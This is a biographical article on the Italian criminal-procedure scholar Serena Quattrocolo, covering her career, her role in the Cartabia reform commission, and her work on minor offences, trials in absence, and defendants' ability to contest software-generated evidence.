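# Serena Quattrocolo: an Italian scholar of criminal procedure and her path to the study of AI in criminal justice

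## Education, university posts and public appointments

Serena Quattrocolo is an Italian scholar of criminal procedure, the rules by which a state investigates, charges and tries people. She is full professor of Italian and European criminal procedure at the University of Turin. Much of her recent work concerns artificial intelligence in criminal justice, particularly how the use of computer-generated evidence or predictions affects a defendant's right to a fair trial, which is also the subject of her 2020 book in English. Her biography for IPAS-EU, an EU-law research project at Turin, lists AI first among her research fields, ahead of trials in the defendant's absence and European criminal procedure.

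Quattrocolo came to AI fairly late. She had been publishing on procedure since 1999, and her first articles on evidence from software date from 2018, when she already held a chair. Most of the known dates in her career come from her Italian CV, dated 28 June 2023, on the website of the Università del Piemonte Orientale (the University of Eastern Piedmont). An English CV on the same site differs on a few points. For instance, her first permanent post starts in January 2008 in the English version, while in the Italian one she cites a rector's decree of 23 April 2008. The Italian CV is fuller and often gives the number of the decree behind an appointment, so its dates are more reliable.

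### From Turin to Alessandria and back

Quattrocolo graduated in law from Turin on 29 October 1999 with full marks and honours. The examiners also awarded her thesis the *dignità di stampa*, a formal opinion that it deserved publication. That November she began assisting at Turin's chair of criminal procedure under Mario Chiavario, where she tutored students in the seminars. In February 2000 she won a funded place on the doctoral programme at Genoa, which she completed in June 2003.

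Chiavario's influence in these years is clear from her publications. Up to 2005 she wrote seven contributions to collective volumes, six of them for books that he edited or co-edited. He also led a national research project on new technologies and the criminal trial, which ran from 2003 to 2005 and included her. Her publications from that time deal with legal aid, the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, petty offences and defendants who fail to appear, so they do not show that her interest in computers began with the project.

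From 2003 she was a research fellow at Turin, with a grant to study investigative powers and judicial cooperation in the European Union and at the International Criminal Court. She also taught on contract at Lumsa, a university in Rome, from the autumn of 2005 until 2011. In 2008 Turin appointed her *ricercatore*, or researcher.

That is the lowest of three ranks, below associate professor and full professor (*ordinario*), which Italian regulations, such as those of the Università di Torino (2023), call the second and first "band". Under a 2010 law, which the Sapienza Università di Roma quotes in its recruitment notices, a researcher needs a national scientific qualification to be promoted to associate professor, and full professors need a separate one. The qualification makes a scholar eligible for a post but does not confer one.

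Quattrocolo's career spans the introduction of the national qualification. In October 2010 a selection board at the University of Salerno found her suitable for an associate professorship, and Turin appointed her to that rank in October 2012, before the first round of the national qualification had produced results. She qualified for a full professorship in that round, in December 2013. Turin made her a full professor from 1 July 2016, and three months later, on 1 October, she moved to Piemonte Orientale's department in Alessandria. The university ministry named her to the commission that awards the qualification in criminal procedure in July 2021 and again in May 2023.

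The Alessandria department combines law with political science, economics and social studies. Its members elected her head on the first ballot on 16 April 2019, for a four-year term, as La Voce Alessandrina reported. She took office and joined the university's academic senate on 1 November 2019. English-language biographies refer to this post as "dean of the Law School".

She has since returned to Turin, at some point between June 2023 and June 2024. Her CV of 28 June 2023 still gives Piemonte Orientale as her university, but the Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino's *Linee di trasformazione del processo penale* (2024), the programme for a public discussion on 17 June 2024, lists her as full professor at Turin. She may have left when her term as head of department was due to end, in the autumn of 2023, but that is only a guess. Giorgio Barberis had become head of the department by July 2025,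 when he signed a notice from the Università del Piemonte Orientale (2025) in that role.

### Work abroad and a journal at home

Most of her foreign appointments fall between 2014 and 2017. In June 2014 the Max Planck Institute for foreign and international criminal law, in Freiburg, gave her a research grant. In the academic year 2014/15 she taught comparative criminal law and the European human rights system at the Centre for Transnational Legal Studies in London, which law schools from several countries run together. Her later arguments about software depend on European human rights law. In June 2016 she was a visiting professor at FGV Direito, a law school in São Paulo, where she taught a course on *Mani pulite* ("Clean Hands"), the Italian corruption investigations of the 1990s.

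She returned to London for 2016/17 as co-director of the Centre and visiting researcher at the Dickson Poon School of Law, King's College. This was also her first year on the staff of Piemonte Orientale, although she lists the London posts under Turin in her CV. In 2022 she held a Braudel Fellowship at the European University Institute in Fiesole, outside Florence. She has published in Italian, English, French and Spanish.

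Her longest affiliation is with the journal *La legislazione penale* ("Criminal legislation"). She joined its editorial staff in 1999, the year of her degree, and her first two listed publications are notes she wrote for it that year. She became editor-in-chief in 2010 and was co-director by 2023. Laura Scomparin, a colleague at Turin, is also an editor, according to NET4FEU, a European project that Quattrocolo leads. Italy's research evaluation agency places the journal in its top class, A. Quattrocolo's early work for it was largely article-by-article commentary on new statutes, sometimes written within months of their passage. She also sits on the boards of two book series, one with the Turin publisher Giappichelli and one with Springer, which published her 2020 book.

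### The Cartabia reform

In 2021 the government asked Quattrocolo, who had spent twenty years reading statutes closely, to help draft a reform to speed up Italy's slow criminal trials. In its impact study for the reform, *Analisi di impatto della regolamentazione (A.I.R.)*, the Justice Ministry counted 1,202 judgments against Italy for excessive length of proceedings between 1959 and 2021, almost twice as many as against Turkey, which had the second most. In return for recovery funds, the European Commission wanted the estimated time to dispose of a criminal case through all three levels of court to fall by a quarter, from 1,393 days in 2019 to 1,045 by the end of June 2026.

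Alfonso Bonafede, then justice minister, presented a reform bill to Parliament in March 2020. On 16 March 2021, while the bill was still before Parliament, his successor, Marta Cartabia, set up a commission of experts to rework it, led by Giorgio Lattanzi, a former president of the Constitutional Court. Quattrocolo was one of its twelve ordinary members and one of four who taught criminal procedure. The other eight were four magistrates, two professors of criminal law, a constitutional lawyer and a practising lawyer. Her university, the Università del Piemonte Orientale, announced the appointment in a short notice titled *Serena Quattrocolo to be part of the pool of experts*.

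The minister's decree gave the commission three jobs. It was to examine the Bonafede bill and the parliamentary hearings on it, to set out the measures most likely to make criminal trials more efficient (with alternatives where the members saw fit), and to draft amendments. It had about seven weeks, from 18 March to 7 May. According to the Commissione Lattanzi's *Relazione finale e proposte di emendamenti al D.D.L. A.C. 2435* (2021), the members split the work among three subcommittees:

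- The first took court documents and their delivery, time limits, appeals, and closer compliance with the EU directive that covers trials in absence.
- The second took investigations, the preliminary hearing, simplified procedures and the trial itself.
- The third took penalties, limitation periods and restorative justice, along with a wider minor-offence rule, under which conduct that is a crime goes unpunished because the harm was slight.

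Quattrocolo had already written at length on two of these subjects, absent defendants and minor offences, including a 2004 monograph on minor offences. The evidence does not establish whether she wrote the corresponding proposals. The report lists the commission's members and its subcommittees without connecting the two, and the proposals appear in the name of the whole commission.

The government used the commission's work as the basis for its own amendments, which it put forward on 14 July 2021, according to a dossier of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Parliament. Rossi (2021), in *La riforma del processo penale tra tecnica e politica*, distinguishes the legal experts' role from the politicians' and attributes the final shape of the reform to Cartabia's amendments, the product of what she called a "mediation". Orlandi, in *Riforma della giustizia penale*, identifies two of the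 experts' ideas that he thought significant and courageous but that were dropped for political reasons: an end to prosecutors' appeals, and a conditional form of dismissal that the commission called "earned".

Parliament passed Law 134 on 27 September 2021. Gatta (2021) calls it the "Cartabia law" in *Riforma della giustizia penale*. Gian Luigi Gatta had been one of the commission's two vice-presidents. Part of the law was an enabling act, in which Parliament sets the principles and leaves the government to write the detailed rules by decree. The ministry formed six working groups for this second round of drafting.

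Quattrocolo's CV places her in two of them. By a decree of 28 October 2021 she joined the second group, under Ernesto Lupo, a former head of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal. Its task was to draft the new rules on the trial at first instance, on trial in absence and on notifications, the formal delivery of court papers. The last two belong together, since a judge can hardly treat a defendant's absence as a choice without knowing whether the papers arrived. In April 2022 she joined the group on the digital criminal trial under Michele Caianiello, a professor at Bologna. In her CV she describes its brief as covering the "trial office" as well, the staff who assist judges with their cases. (The ministry's study has April 2021 for the decree behind this group. That must be a slip, because the law that the groups were implementing did not yet exist.)

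Here too the ministry credits the groups collectively, and its study names only their coordinators. The groups' work contributed to Legislative Decree 150 of 2022. When the government postponed the decree's entry into force, Quattrocolo published an article in *La legislazione penale* whose title translates as "Why the postponement of Legislative Decree 150/2022 is a defeat for criminal justice". In May and June 2023 she lectured in Trento and to the criminal bar of Vicenza on the new rules about notifications and absence. Gatta and Mitja Gialuz, another member of the commission, directed a four-volume commentary on the reform, and the Turin bar association's programme lists her among its editors.

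The journal had run a forum on the commission's proposals much earlier. One contributor, Romano, complained in *La riforma del sistema penale* that Italy was making changes under pressure from Europe that it should have made on its own.

### Four legal ideas

Quattrocolo's writing, on petty offences as much as on algorithms, turns on four ideas that Italian lawyers take for granted.

Article 112 of the Italian Constitution requires prosecutors to bring criminal proceedings, a duty known as mandatory prosecution. A prosecutor may not drop a case because it is trivial or because the office is busy. A prosecutor who finds too little to support a charge asks a judge to close the file, which happens in about 40 per cent of cases, by the ministry's figures. The grounds for closing a file must come from the law, so Italian attempts to reduce the caseload often take the form of new statutes.

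The adversarial principle, in Italian *contraddittorio*, is the rule that both parties test evidence and argument before a judge. Parliament wrote it into Article 111 of the Constitution in November 1999, a few weeks after Quattrocolo graduated. In practice, what a witness told the police is not normally enough to convict, and the witness has to come to court and answer questions from both sides.

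Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a fair trial is a fair hearing within a reasonable time before an independent court. Anyone facing a criminal charge also has at least the right to know the accusation in detail, to have time and means to prepare a defence, to have a lawyer, to question prosecution witnesses, and to have an interpreter if necessary. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated these rights.

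Equality of arms is the part of a fair trial that requires each side to have a reasonable chance to present its case without a substantial disadvantage against the other. The Strasbourg court developed the idea in its judgments; the phrase does not appear in Article 6. It overlaps with the adversarial principle, but a trial can satisfy one without the other. If a judge relies on a document that neither party has seen, the parties are equal but the trial is not adversarial. If the court hears the prosecution's expert but refuses to hear one for the defence, the defendant may be free to dispute everything the expert says and still be at a disadvantage, because the defence has no one with the knowledge to do so.

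## Earlier work: minor offences, changed charges and absent defendants

### Minor offences

Quattrocolo's first major subject was petty crime. It is awkward for a country with mandatory prosecution, where a case about a shoplifted bar of soap can go through three levels of court.

A court can avoid punishing trivial conduct by acquitting on the ground that there was no crime. Many Italian lawyers hold that conduct that fits the words of a criminal statute is not a crime if it neither harms nor endangers anything the statute protects. Under the minor-offence rule, by contrast, there was a crime and it did some harm. Panebianco (2020) points out that an acquittal for want of any offence lacks the preclusive effects of a finding that the offence was too slight to punish. That finding goes on the defendant's record and can count against them if they offend again.

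Neither of these gives an Italian prosecutor discretion over whether to prosecute, because the prosecutor has to show a judge that the case meets conditions set by law. A French prosecutor, by contrast, may decide that a prosecution is not worthwhile even when there is a known suspect and an apparent crime.

Italy first adopted such conditions for juveniles in 1988, then for cases before justices of the peace in 2000. These lay magistrates try minor assaults, threats and similar offences. Under Article 34 of the 2000 decree, a justice of the peace can end a case if the harm or danger was slight, the conduct was occasional and the person's fault was small. The justice also considers how the proceedings might affect the suspect's work, studies, family or health. Victims can influence the decision, and once the prosecutor has brought a charge, either the victim or the defendant can stop the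 justice from ending the case this way. Article 35 lets a case end when the offender has made good the damage. Quattrocolo's CV at the Università del Piemonte Orientale lists a commentary on Article 35 from 2001 and a longer one on both articles from 2002.

Her first monograph, *Esiguità del fatto e regole per l'esercizio dell'azione penale* ("The slightness of the offence and the rules for prosecution"), followed two years later, in 2004. Its detailed table of contents gives a fair idea of her position. She treats mandatory prosecution as a ban on arbitrary choice, including by the individual prosecutor, and makes a judge's control over decisions not to prosecute central to it. She sorts the tests for a minor offence into objective ones, such as the size of the harm, and subjective ones, such as a young defendant's educational needs. In one heading, she calls Article 34 a balanced mixture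 of the two that risks losing its balance.

She concludes by favouring the importance of the interest that the offence protects and the classic objective measures as criteria. She also proposes conditional dismissal with scrutiny by a judge, as did the 2021 commission. Her preference for objective tests fits her reading of mandatory prosecution, since it is hard to show that two shoplifters received the same treatment if the decision depends on their family circumstances.

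Article 131-bis of the Criminal Code extended the rule to adults in the ordinary courts in 2015. It applied to offences with a maximum prison sentence of five years or less. The judge had to find that the harm or danger was particularly slight, based on its size and how the person acted, and that the behaviour was not habitual. During the investigation, a prosecutor can ask the judge to apply the rule, and the suspect and the victim may object before the judge decides. Suspects have some reason to object, because a judge who applies the rule assumes that they committed the offence.

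Quattrocolo edited a book on the new rule that year, and in 2015 and 2016 she published three more pieces on it. One title calls the reform "long-awaited". Another article, "The other side of the coin", is about the reform's effect on procedure.

Early critics said that Article 131-bis breached Article 112 of the Constitution. Barbiera and Udine (2019), in *La particolare tenuità del fatto*, reject this criticism, arguing that some acts are harmful but not harmful enough to justify a trial and a penalty. That is a good explanation of why such a rule might be sensible, but two prosecutors can still read "particularly slight" differently.

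Quattrocolo herself concedes more in *La questione della discrezionalità dell'azione penale*, the text of a talk she gave in Florence in May 2024, where she compares Italy with systems that let prosecutors choose whether to prosecute. French law has added a third group of outcomes, including repair of the damage, because there were too many cases to handle by only charging or dropping them. She sees a resemblance to Italy's minor-offence rule, since prosecutors in both countries sort cases by looking at the particular act and the person behind it. If the French arrangements count as discretion, she says, the hybridisation of the Italian system is already far advanced.

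She also uses the comparison to argue for keeping the duty to prosecute. Italy's justice minister had talked of rewriting Article 112 to give prosecutors discretion and so relieve the courts. But French prosecutors have discretion, and it did not solve their caseload problem.

What she wants to protect is equal treatment. On that ground she accepts the priority criteria that a 2021 law provided for, under which Parliament sets general guidelines and each prosecutor's office decides which cases to take first. The criteria bind the individual prosecutor, and every office must have them, even one that is not overloaded. (When she spoke, Parliament had yet to pass the guidelines.)

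Another change from the same reform worries her more. A prosecutor must now ask to close the file if the evidence offers no reasonable prospect of conviction. She thinks this standard works at the preliminary hearing, where a judge hears both sides before deciding whether to send the defendant to trial. At the end of the investigation, both sides may not yet have been heard. A conviction may look unlikely only because the prosecutor missed a line of inquiry, and the judge who reviews the request starts with only the prosecutor's file. She would therefore let more cases through at that point and filter more strictly at the hearing. Several of the scholars she cites do not think the change erodes mandatory prosecution, and her proposal would put more people through a hearing when the aim is to hold fewer.

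The scope of the minor-offence rule has continued to expand. Since the 2022 reform, eligibility under Article 131-bis has depended on an offence's minimum sentence instead of its maximum, and the rule covers most offences with a minimum of two years or less. Judges may also consider what the offender did after the offence.

### Reclassification of the charge

In an Italian trial, the prosecutor decides which facts to charge, and the judge decides what crime they amount to. Lawyers express the judge's role with the Latin maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". Training material from the Scuola superiore della magistratura, the school for Italian judges and prosecutors, describes this role as a duty that applies at every stage of a case.

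Article 521 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the court to send the case back to the prosecutor if the facts turn out to differ from those in the charge. If the court disagrees only about the legal label, it can change the label and carry on, provided that the new offence falls within its jurisdiction. This power, called reclassification of the charge, is wide because since 1996 the Court of Cassation has treated the facts as different only where their essential elements have changed radically.

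Defendants respond to the offence charged as well as the alleged facts, because each offence has its own elements, penalty and limitation period, the time after which the state can no longer convict. A lawyer preparing for one offence may not call a witness who would matter if the charge changed to another.

Quattrocolo took this up in 2009, asking in the title of an article whether Strasbourg had issued "an invitation to rethink" *iura novit curia*. Her second monograph, *Riqualificazione del fatto nella sentenza penale e tutela del contraddittorio* (2011), is about reclassification in the judgment and the protection of the adversarial principle. According to its abstract, she traces the maxim to procedures such as the civil trial, where the parties control what is in dispute, and follows the judge's power to reclassify through the Italian codes since unification. She examines this power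 at each level of court, in special procedures and in decisions on pre-trial measures. In her description, the statutory sources are terse and the courts have built up a large body of case law beyond them. She uses the Strasbourg judgments to reconsider where the power belongs.

The judgment in *Drassich v. Italy* revived the subject. Prosecutors had charged Mauro Drassich with corruption for allegedly taking payment for acts contrary to his official duties, and a court of appeal convicted him in 2002. He appealed to the Court of Cassation. By then the limitation period for simple corruption was an issue, and a successful plea that it had expired would have ended that part of the case. In 2004 the court rejected his appeal and reclassified the same facts as "corruption in judicial acts".

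That offence carries a heavier penalty and so a longer limitation period. It also requires the aim of favouring or harming a party to a court case. Drassich learned of the new charge only from the final judgment, which he could not appeal to another Italian court. He therefore had no chance to argue that the payments lacked that aim or that the new charge was wrong.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation on 11 December 2007. According to the Camera dei deputati's summary, the Court accepted that judges could reclassify the facts but held that Drassich should have known about the change beforehand. Only a new trial or a reopening of the old one would put this right. Article 6 requires that defendants be told the "nature and cause" of the accusation, meaning the legal label given to the facts and the facts themselves.

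The Italian courts then reopened Drassich's case, and in November 2008 the Court of Cassation told him that it might use the heavier label. His lawyer argued the point at a new hearing, but in May 2009 the court applied the label again and upheld the conviction. Drassich went back to the Court in Strasbourg, which found no violation in February 2018 because he had now been able to exercise his right to argue about the label before the court chose it. Quattrocolo followed these steps in a series of articles, including one from 2013 in *Diritto penale contemporaneo* whose title describes the affair as "a crossroads of unresolved questions".

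The usual defence of the Italian rule is that judges are subject to the law, and that a prosecutor's mistake should not decide which law applies. *Drassich* is compatible with that argument, because a court can warn the parties and still correct the mistake. The harder dispute is about timing. Teaching material from the Scuola superiore della magistratura cites a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Cassation held that a first-instance judge may reclassify the offence in the judgment itself without breaching *Drassich*. The reasoning is that the defendant can contest the new classification on appeal, which Drassich could not do.

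When a court changes the legal label of an offence, an appeal does not fully protect the defendant. Defendants in Italy can ask for an abbreviated trial, which reduces the sentence, or for probation, which suspends the trial and can end the case. They have to ask early, and the label may affect whether they qualify or would want to. *Riqualificazione del fatto e riti alternativi*, a 2020 note, reports a constitutional challenge to Article 521 over this problem. The judge who raised it thought that courts could already invite the parties to argue about a new label, but that the law then left the defence without adequate rights.

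EU law has offered defendants little help here. In the *Moro* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Italy could let defendants ask for a negotiated sentence when the facts changed but not when only the legal label did. Since the 2022 reform, a judge at the preliminary hearing who thinks the label is wrong must invite the prosecutor to correct it. This doesn't help a defendant whose judge reconsiders the label at the end of the trial. In a case that reached the Corte di cassazione (2026), the defence was still arguing that the judge should have raised the new label in time for a request for probation.

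### Trial in absence

Until 2014, Italian courts could try defendants who failed to appear, under a procedure called *contumacia* (default), as long as the papers had been lawfully delivered. Lawful delivery included delivery to a lawyer whom the defendant had never met, so the law treated people who chose to stay away the same as people who did not know about the trial. One judge, in *Il processo all'assente consapevole*, recalls feeling that it was useless and unjust to try people who did not know, and says that most of the untraceable defendants were foreigners. The judge does not object to trying defendants who freely choose to stay away.

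*Sejdovic v. Italy* is an example of a case in which a court convicted an absent defendant. In 1992 a man died of a gunshot wound at a travellers' camp in Rome. The police could not find the suspect, Ismet Sejdovic, and the authorities declared him a fugitive. In 1996 a Rome court convicted him of murder and sentenced him to more than 21 years in prison. His court-appointed lawyer did not appeal. German police arrested him in Hamburg in 1999, but Germany refused to extradite him because Italian law did not sufficiently guarantee that he could have a new trial.

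The Strasbourg court ruled against Italy in 2004, and its Grand Chamber confirmed the result in 2006. The judges held that the defendant had not given up his right to answer the charges, because nobody had shown that he knew of them. He had left home soon after the killing, which looks like flight, but the judges did not consider that enough.

Italy changed its law in 2005, between the two judgments. People convicted in default could now appeal after the deadline unless they had actually known of the case and had chosen not to appear or appeal. Quattrocolo wrote a piece on this new entitlement, with the word "right" in quotation marks in its title. She also wrote a commentary on another part of the law, which sent later court papers straight to the defendant's chosen lawyer. In her view, if the defendant had named an address for receiving papers, they should go there instead. In 2008 she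 published an encyclopedia entry on default.

Parliament abolished default in 2014. If a court could not establish that an untraceable defendant knew of the case, it had to suspend the trial. Otherwise it could try the defendant as "absent", relying on signs of that knowledge, such as an earlier arrest, a chosen lawyer or a declared address. Quattrocolo summed up the change in the title of an article for *Diritto penale contemporaneo*: the defaulter yields the stage to the absentee, while the untraceable defendant leaves it.

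Five years later she and Stefano Ruggeri edited *Personal Participation in Criminal Proceedings*, a comparative volume of about 750 pages on trial in absence and defendants' rights to take part in their trials in Europe. Her CV lists three chapters in it, including a comparative one of about sixty pages.

The 2014 law was weak because the signs it relied on could show that a person knew of an investigation without showing that they knew of the trial. Someone stopped by the police might give the address of a court-appointed lawyer, never speak to that lawyer again, and still count as informed. The remedy after a final conviction was also narrow, because convicted people had to prove that their ignorance was not their own fault.

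The Court of Cassation tried to repair this in two rulings in 2020. In *Darwish* it held that an address at a court-appointed lawyer's office was not enough by itself and that judges had to check whether lawyer and client had really formed a professional relationship. In *Ramadze* the Florence court of appeal had refused to reopen a man's conviction because he had not reported a change of address. The Court of Cassation set the refusal aside and said that only people who had deliberately avoided learning of the trial should lose the remedy.

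Quattrocolo understood the court's aim but doubted that the statute allowed it. She wrote in 2021 that Parliament had not changed the rules on delivery, which still treated many indirect forms of delivery as sufficient notice. She also thought that the court had blurred two questions that Strasbourg keeps separate. The first is whether the authorities actually got the summons to the defendant, which the state alone must prove. The second is whether the defendant chose to miss the trial, and it arises only if the summons reached the defendant, because people cannot choose to miss a trial they have not heard of. A person who dodges the summons does not, strictly, know of it, so on the court's own premise that uncertainty means suspension, that person's trial should be suspended too. The new reading also did little for defendants who knew of the trial but could neither attend nor tell the court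 why.

An obvious difficulty with her argument is that a literal reading would have left people like Ramadze with nothing until Parliament acted. Parliament did so soon afterwards, and the new rules took effect on 30 December 2022 (Giungi, 2023). The judges of the Tribunale di Vicenza describe them as an attempt to recover knowledge that is "real and certain" and not merely formal.

A court may now proceed in the defendant's absence if the defendant received the summons in person or through someone expressly authorised to accept it, or expressly gave up the right to attend. Otherwise, the judge must find it proved that the defendant knows of the trial and is staying away by choice. If the judge cannot, the judge closes the case for the time being and the police keep looking for the defendant. Mantovani (2023), in *Riforma Cartabia*, points out that the first route does not always rest on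 an express waiver. After such delivery, the law in effect expects the defendant to know of the trial. The law also provides wider remedies for mistakes, including a new period in which to appeal.

The reform kept one exception that is hard to reconcile with Quattrocolo's two questions. A court can still try fugitives and others in their absence if they have deliberately avoided learning of the trial. She had found few Strasbourg judgments that clearly supported this. The EU's Court of Justice was more receptive in a 2022 ruling. Grisonich, in *La CGUE su processo in absentia e rimedi restitutori*, reads the ruling as protecting the right to attend while barring its abuse. In her own comment on the ruling, Quattrocolo calls the court's position "not a foregone conclusion".

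Drassich knew about his trial but not which offence the court would convict him of, while Sejdovic, as far as anyone could prove, did not know he was being tried at all. Article 6 gives defendants the right to be told the nature and cause of the accusation against them. This covers both cases, because a defendant must first learn that there is an accusation. Both men had lawyers, but neither lawyer could present his client's answer to the accusation that led to the conviction.

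## From the right to answer a charge to evidence produced by software

Defendants gain little from knowing the charge if they cannot dispute the evidence for it. Since 2017, much of Quattrocolo's work has been about cases of this problem where the evidence comes from a computer program whose workings the defence cannot examine.

### The turn to algorithms

Quattrocolo had already worked on subjects related to technology, both in Chiavario's project and elsewhere. Her chapter in a 2009 book on Italy's DNA database covered the practical side of compulsory sampling, such as taking samples from people who lack legal capacity, recording the procedure and destroying the material afterwards. From 2012 to 2015, according to her CV at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, she took part in another national project, on the logic, psychology and neuroscience of decisions in criminal justice. None of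 her publications from these years mentions software in its title.

In November 2016 she gave a talk in Grenoble on how Italian authorities exchange data within the EU, which became a chapter in French the next year. Algorithms first appear in her list of talks on 27 April 2017, when she spoke at the University of Sussex on their use in criminal proceedings and the equality of arms. She continued to speak on her old subject as well, lecturing in Pavia five days later on the limits of the adversarial principle. In June she spoke on "Algorithms and Fair Trial" at a conference on computing and philosophy at Stanford, and in September, in Luxembourg, on a defendant's right to see the case file.

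Her first publications on the new subject appeared in 2018. She wrote two chapters with Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at Turin, and an article of her own on "automated evidence" and the European Convention. One of the joint chapters, *The impact of AI on criminal law, and its twofold procedures*, appeared in a research handbook on the law of AI. That October she gave a lecture in Parma that sets out her argument briefly and clearly. It was published in 2019 as *Equo processo penale e sfide della società algoritmica* ("Fair criminal trial and the challenges of the algorithmic society"). She does not say in the lecture or in her CV why she took up the subject.

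In 2020 Quattrocolo published *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings*, a 230-page book in three parts. In the first, she defines her terms and excludes policing and crime prevention, which other writers had already covered at length. The second part is about evidence, including new automated methods of investigation and the new kinds of proof that AI systems generate. She uses the case law of the European Court of Human Rights to ask when such proof is reliable and whether courts should admit it. The third part is about prediction in judicial decisions.

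She later accepted invitations to serve as an expert trainer on a 2022 course on AI and law at Italy's school for judges and prosecutors, and to write the Italian report for an international colloquium on AI and criminal justice in Buenos Aires in 2023. Lawyers evidently think she is worth consulting on the subject, though they may not accept her argument.

### Evidence that a machine produces

Automatically generated evidence is information that a computer system has produced or processed with little or no human judgement, and that is used as proof. An ordinary stored message is different because a person wrote it and the phone only stored it. The Court of Cassation treats WhatsApp messages in a phone's memory as documents, which the police may acquire by photographing the screen, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Criminal proceedings, simplified acquisition of WhatsApp messages by photo*.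 Someone must still establish that the messages are authentic, but the argument in court will usually be about who wrote them and what they meant, and the parties can question a witness about both.

Quattrocolo gives the example of a "smart" refrigerator that switches on whenever people's presence warms the room. If there is a murder in that room, the refrigerator's log may help investigators work out when somebody was there. Nobody wrote the log, so there is nobody to cross-examine about it. Its value depends on the sensor, the software and whether something else, such as an oven, could have warmed the room.

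The boundary between the two kinds of evidence is not sharp. A phone company's record of which mast a phone connected to is close to raw data. Calculating a position from several masts takes more processing, and using machine learning to estimate that the owner was in a particular shop takes much more. Even a stored message normally reaches the court after a program has copied it from the phone and arranged it in a report.

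### From reliability to equality of arms

Quattrocolo starts from the right to contest evidence. In *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991), the Strasbourg court held that each party must know what the other has submitted and have a real rather than "purely hypothetical" chance to dispute it. In *Bykov v. Russia* (2009), the court asked whether the defendant could challenge the authenticity of the evidence and oppose its use, and whether the way the authorities had obtained it cast doubt on its accuracy. She concludes that a fair trial gives the defence a chance to challenge the accuracy of the evidence against it.

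That is a sound reading, but the Court has not made it a rule of exclusion. It leaves admissibility to national law and considers whether the trial as a whole was fair. In *Svetina v. Slovenia* (2018), which Quattrocolo discusses, investigators had examined a phone without the required authorisation, but the Court observed that the conviction rested on other, lawfully gathered evidence. A defendant who shows that software is opaque must therefore also show that this affected the fairness of the trial. Quattrocolo concludes cautiously that there may be grounds for finding a violation of Article 6 if nobody can check an algorithm's output afterwards.

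Her next premise is that opacity makes the reliability of such evidence, in the words of the 2018 chapter's abstract, almost impossible to disprove. In the lecture she first assumes that refuting a program's result requires its source code, the instructions that programmers write, then concludes that even the code may not be enough. Only specialists can read it. Open-source code, which anyone may inspect, does not guarantee a useful check unless the designers made it possible to explain later how the program got from its inputs to its results. Police can rarely use open-source programs for covert surveillance, because surveillance tools depend on secrecy about how they work. When a program learns from data, even its makers may be unable to verify a result afterwards. According to Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, making some of these systems fully explainable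 would mean giving up the complexity that makes them useful.

Software can, however, be tested without its source code by running it on data whose contents are already known. The US standards institute NIST publishes tests of this kind for software that extracts data from phones, and other laboratories can run them and share the results. The first outside report came from a public defender's office in Missouri, according to *Hacking Tools Get Peer Reviewed, Too*, an article on the institute's website. In a draft review of digital forensics, NIST concluded that the techniques rest on established computer science and are considered reliable "when used appropriately".

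Quattrocolo's premise is therefore too strong for a widely sold program that anyone can buy and test. It is more convincing for a hacking tool that the police keep secret, or for a learning system that has changed since the investigation. Good test results also show how a program usually performs, not whether it was right in a particular defendant's case. Mistakes in routine processing can affect many people. Casey and colleagues (2020) report that errors with phone-location data led the Danish authorities to review over 10,000 cases.

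In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin objected that a company's trade secrets hid how its software had scored him for sentencing. The state's supreme court rejected the objection because he could use the manual to compare the inputs with his scores. Quattrocolo thinks the court failed to separate objections to the software's secrecy from objections to the psychological theory behind it. An expert can criticise a published theory without seeing any code, but needs the code to criticise a secret weighting of the inputs. A judge could let a defence expert inspect the code in confidence, which would address the trade-secret problem but not Quattrocolo's point about programs that even their makers cannot explain.

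She then argues that the prosecution gains an advantage because it has the best technology and the defence lacks the means to refute the results. She accepts that this imbalance is as old as expert evidence and that DNA profiling produced a version of it, but she thinks software produces the most extreme version, partly because of its effect on judges. A judge who hears no concrete objection from the defence has little reason to doubt a digital result and may come to assume it is free of error.

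The police often buy their software and cannot read its code any more than the defence can. If neither side can read the code, the problem looks more like a breach of the adversarial principle than of equality of arms. The prosecution still has a practical advantage, because it chose the program, has people trained to use it and had the phone first.

An independent expert could reduce that advantage if the defendant can find one. Computer Weekly reports that police forces in Britain have their own digital forensic units, while defendants who cannot pay depend on legal aid. Legal aid spending per person fell by 39.5 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2024, and few experts are able and willing to do defence work. Corroboration can also help if it is independent. A witness's agreement adds little if detectives reveal where the phone was before asking where its owner was.

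She ends her argument by moving from privacy to equality of arms. To protect privacy, she wants specific rules for trojans, the programs that police plant on a device to copy its data or switch on its microphone. But privacy law is mainly about whether the state may obtain the data. A refrigerator's log can be wrong even if the police have a valid warrant for it or the refrigerator belongs to the victim, so she thinks Article 6 can be at stake even when nobody's privacy has been violated.

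In *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2022) she looks for a remedy in existing Italian law. Under Article 189 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a judge who receives a kind of evidence that the code does not regulate must hear both parties on whether it can establish the facts. With facial recognition, for instance, they would discuss whether the system identifies a person or only finds similarities between two images, which may be of poor quality. The defence can object at this hearing, but it still needs the means to challenge the evidence. She warns that without such scrutiny, faith in the machine could revive "legal proof", the old system in which the law fixed the weight of each piece of evidence in advance.

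### A disputed phone

Quattrocolo turned to computer scientists at her university for that. With Cosimo Anglano, Massimo Canonico and Marco Guazzone, she wrote the paper *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges* (2020), published in *Global Jurist*. They repeat the case for moving from privacy to equality of arms and add that the main legal problems need mainly technical solutions. As an example, they present methods for assessing whether digital evidence from mobile devices and conversations is complete and correct. They argue that lawyers cannot settle such questions with legal expertise alone, and predict that no legal theory that ignores computing will survive.

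A hypothetical case illustrates the two checks. Someone is attacked in Turin at 20:30 on a July evening. The police use a program to extract the data from a suspect's phone, and its report includes a WhatsApp message, timed at 20:14, in which he tells a friend that he is outside the victim's house. He says he went there two hours later and that the report omits a message explaining why.

The time of the message may be incorrect. The app stores it as a number counted from a fixed date, and the extraction program converts that number into a clock time. If the program used universal time instead of Italian summer time, he sent the message at 22:14, well after the attack. A defence expert can find the stored number and convert it again. The expert needs a copy of the extracted data to do this, not just the printed report, but does not need the source code.

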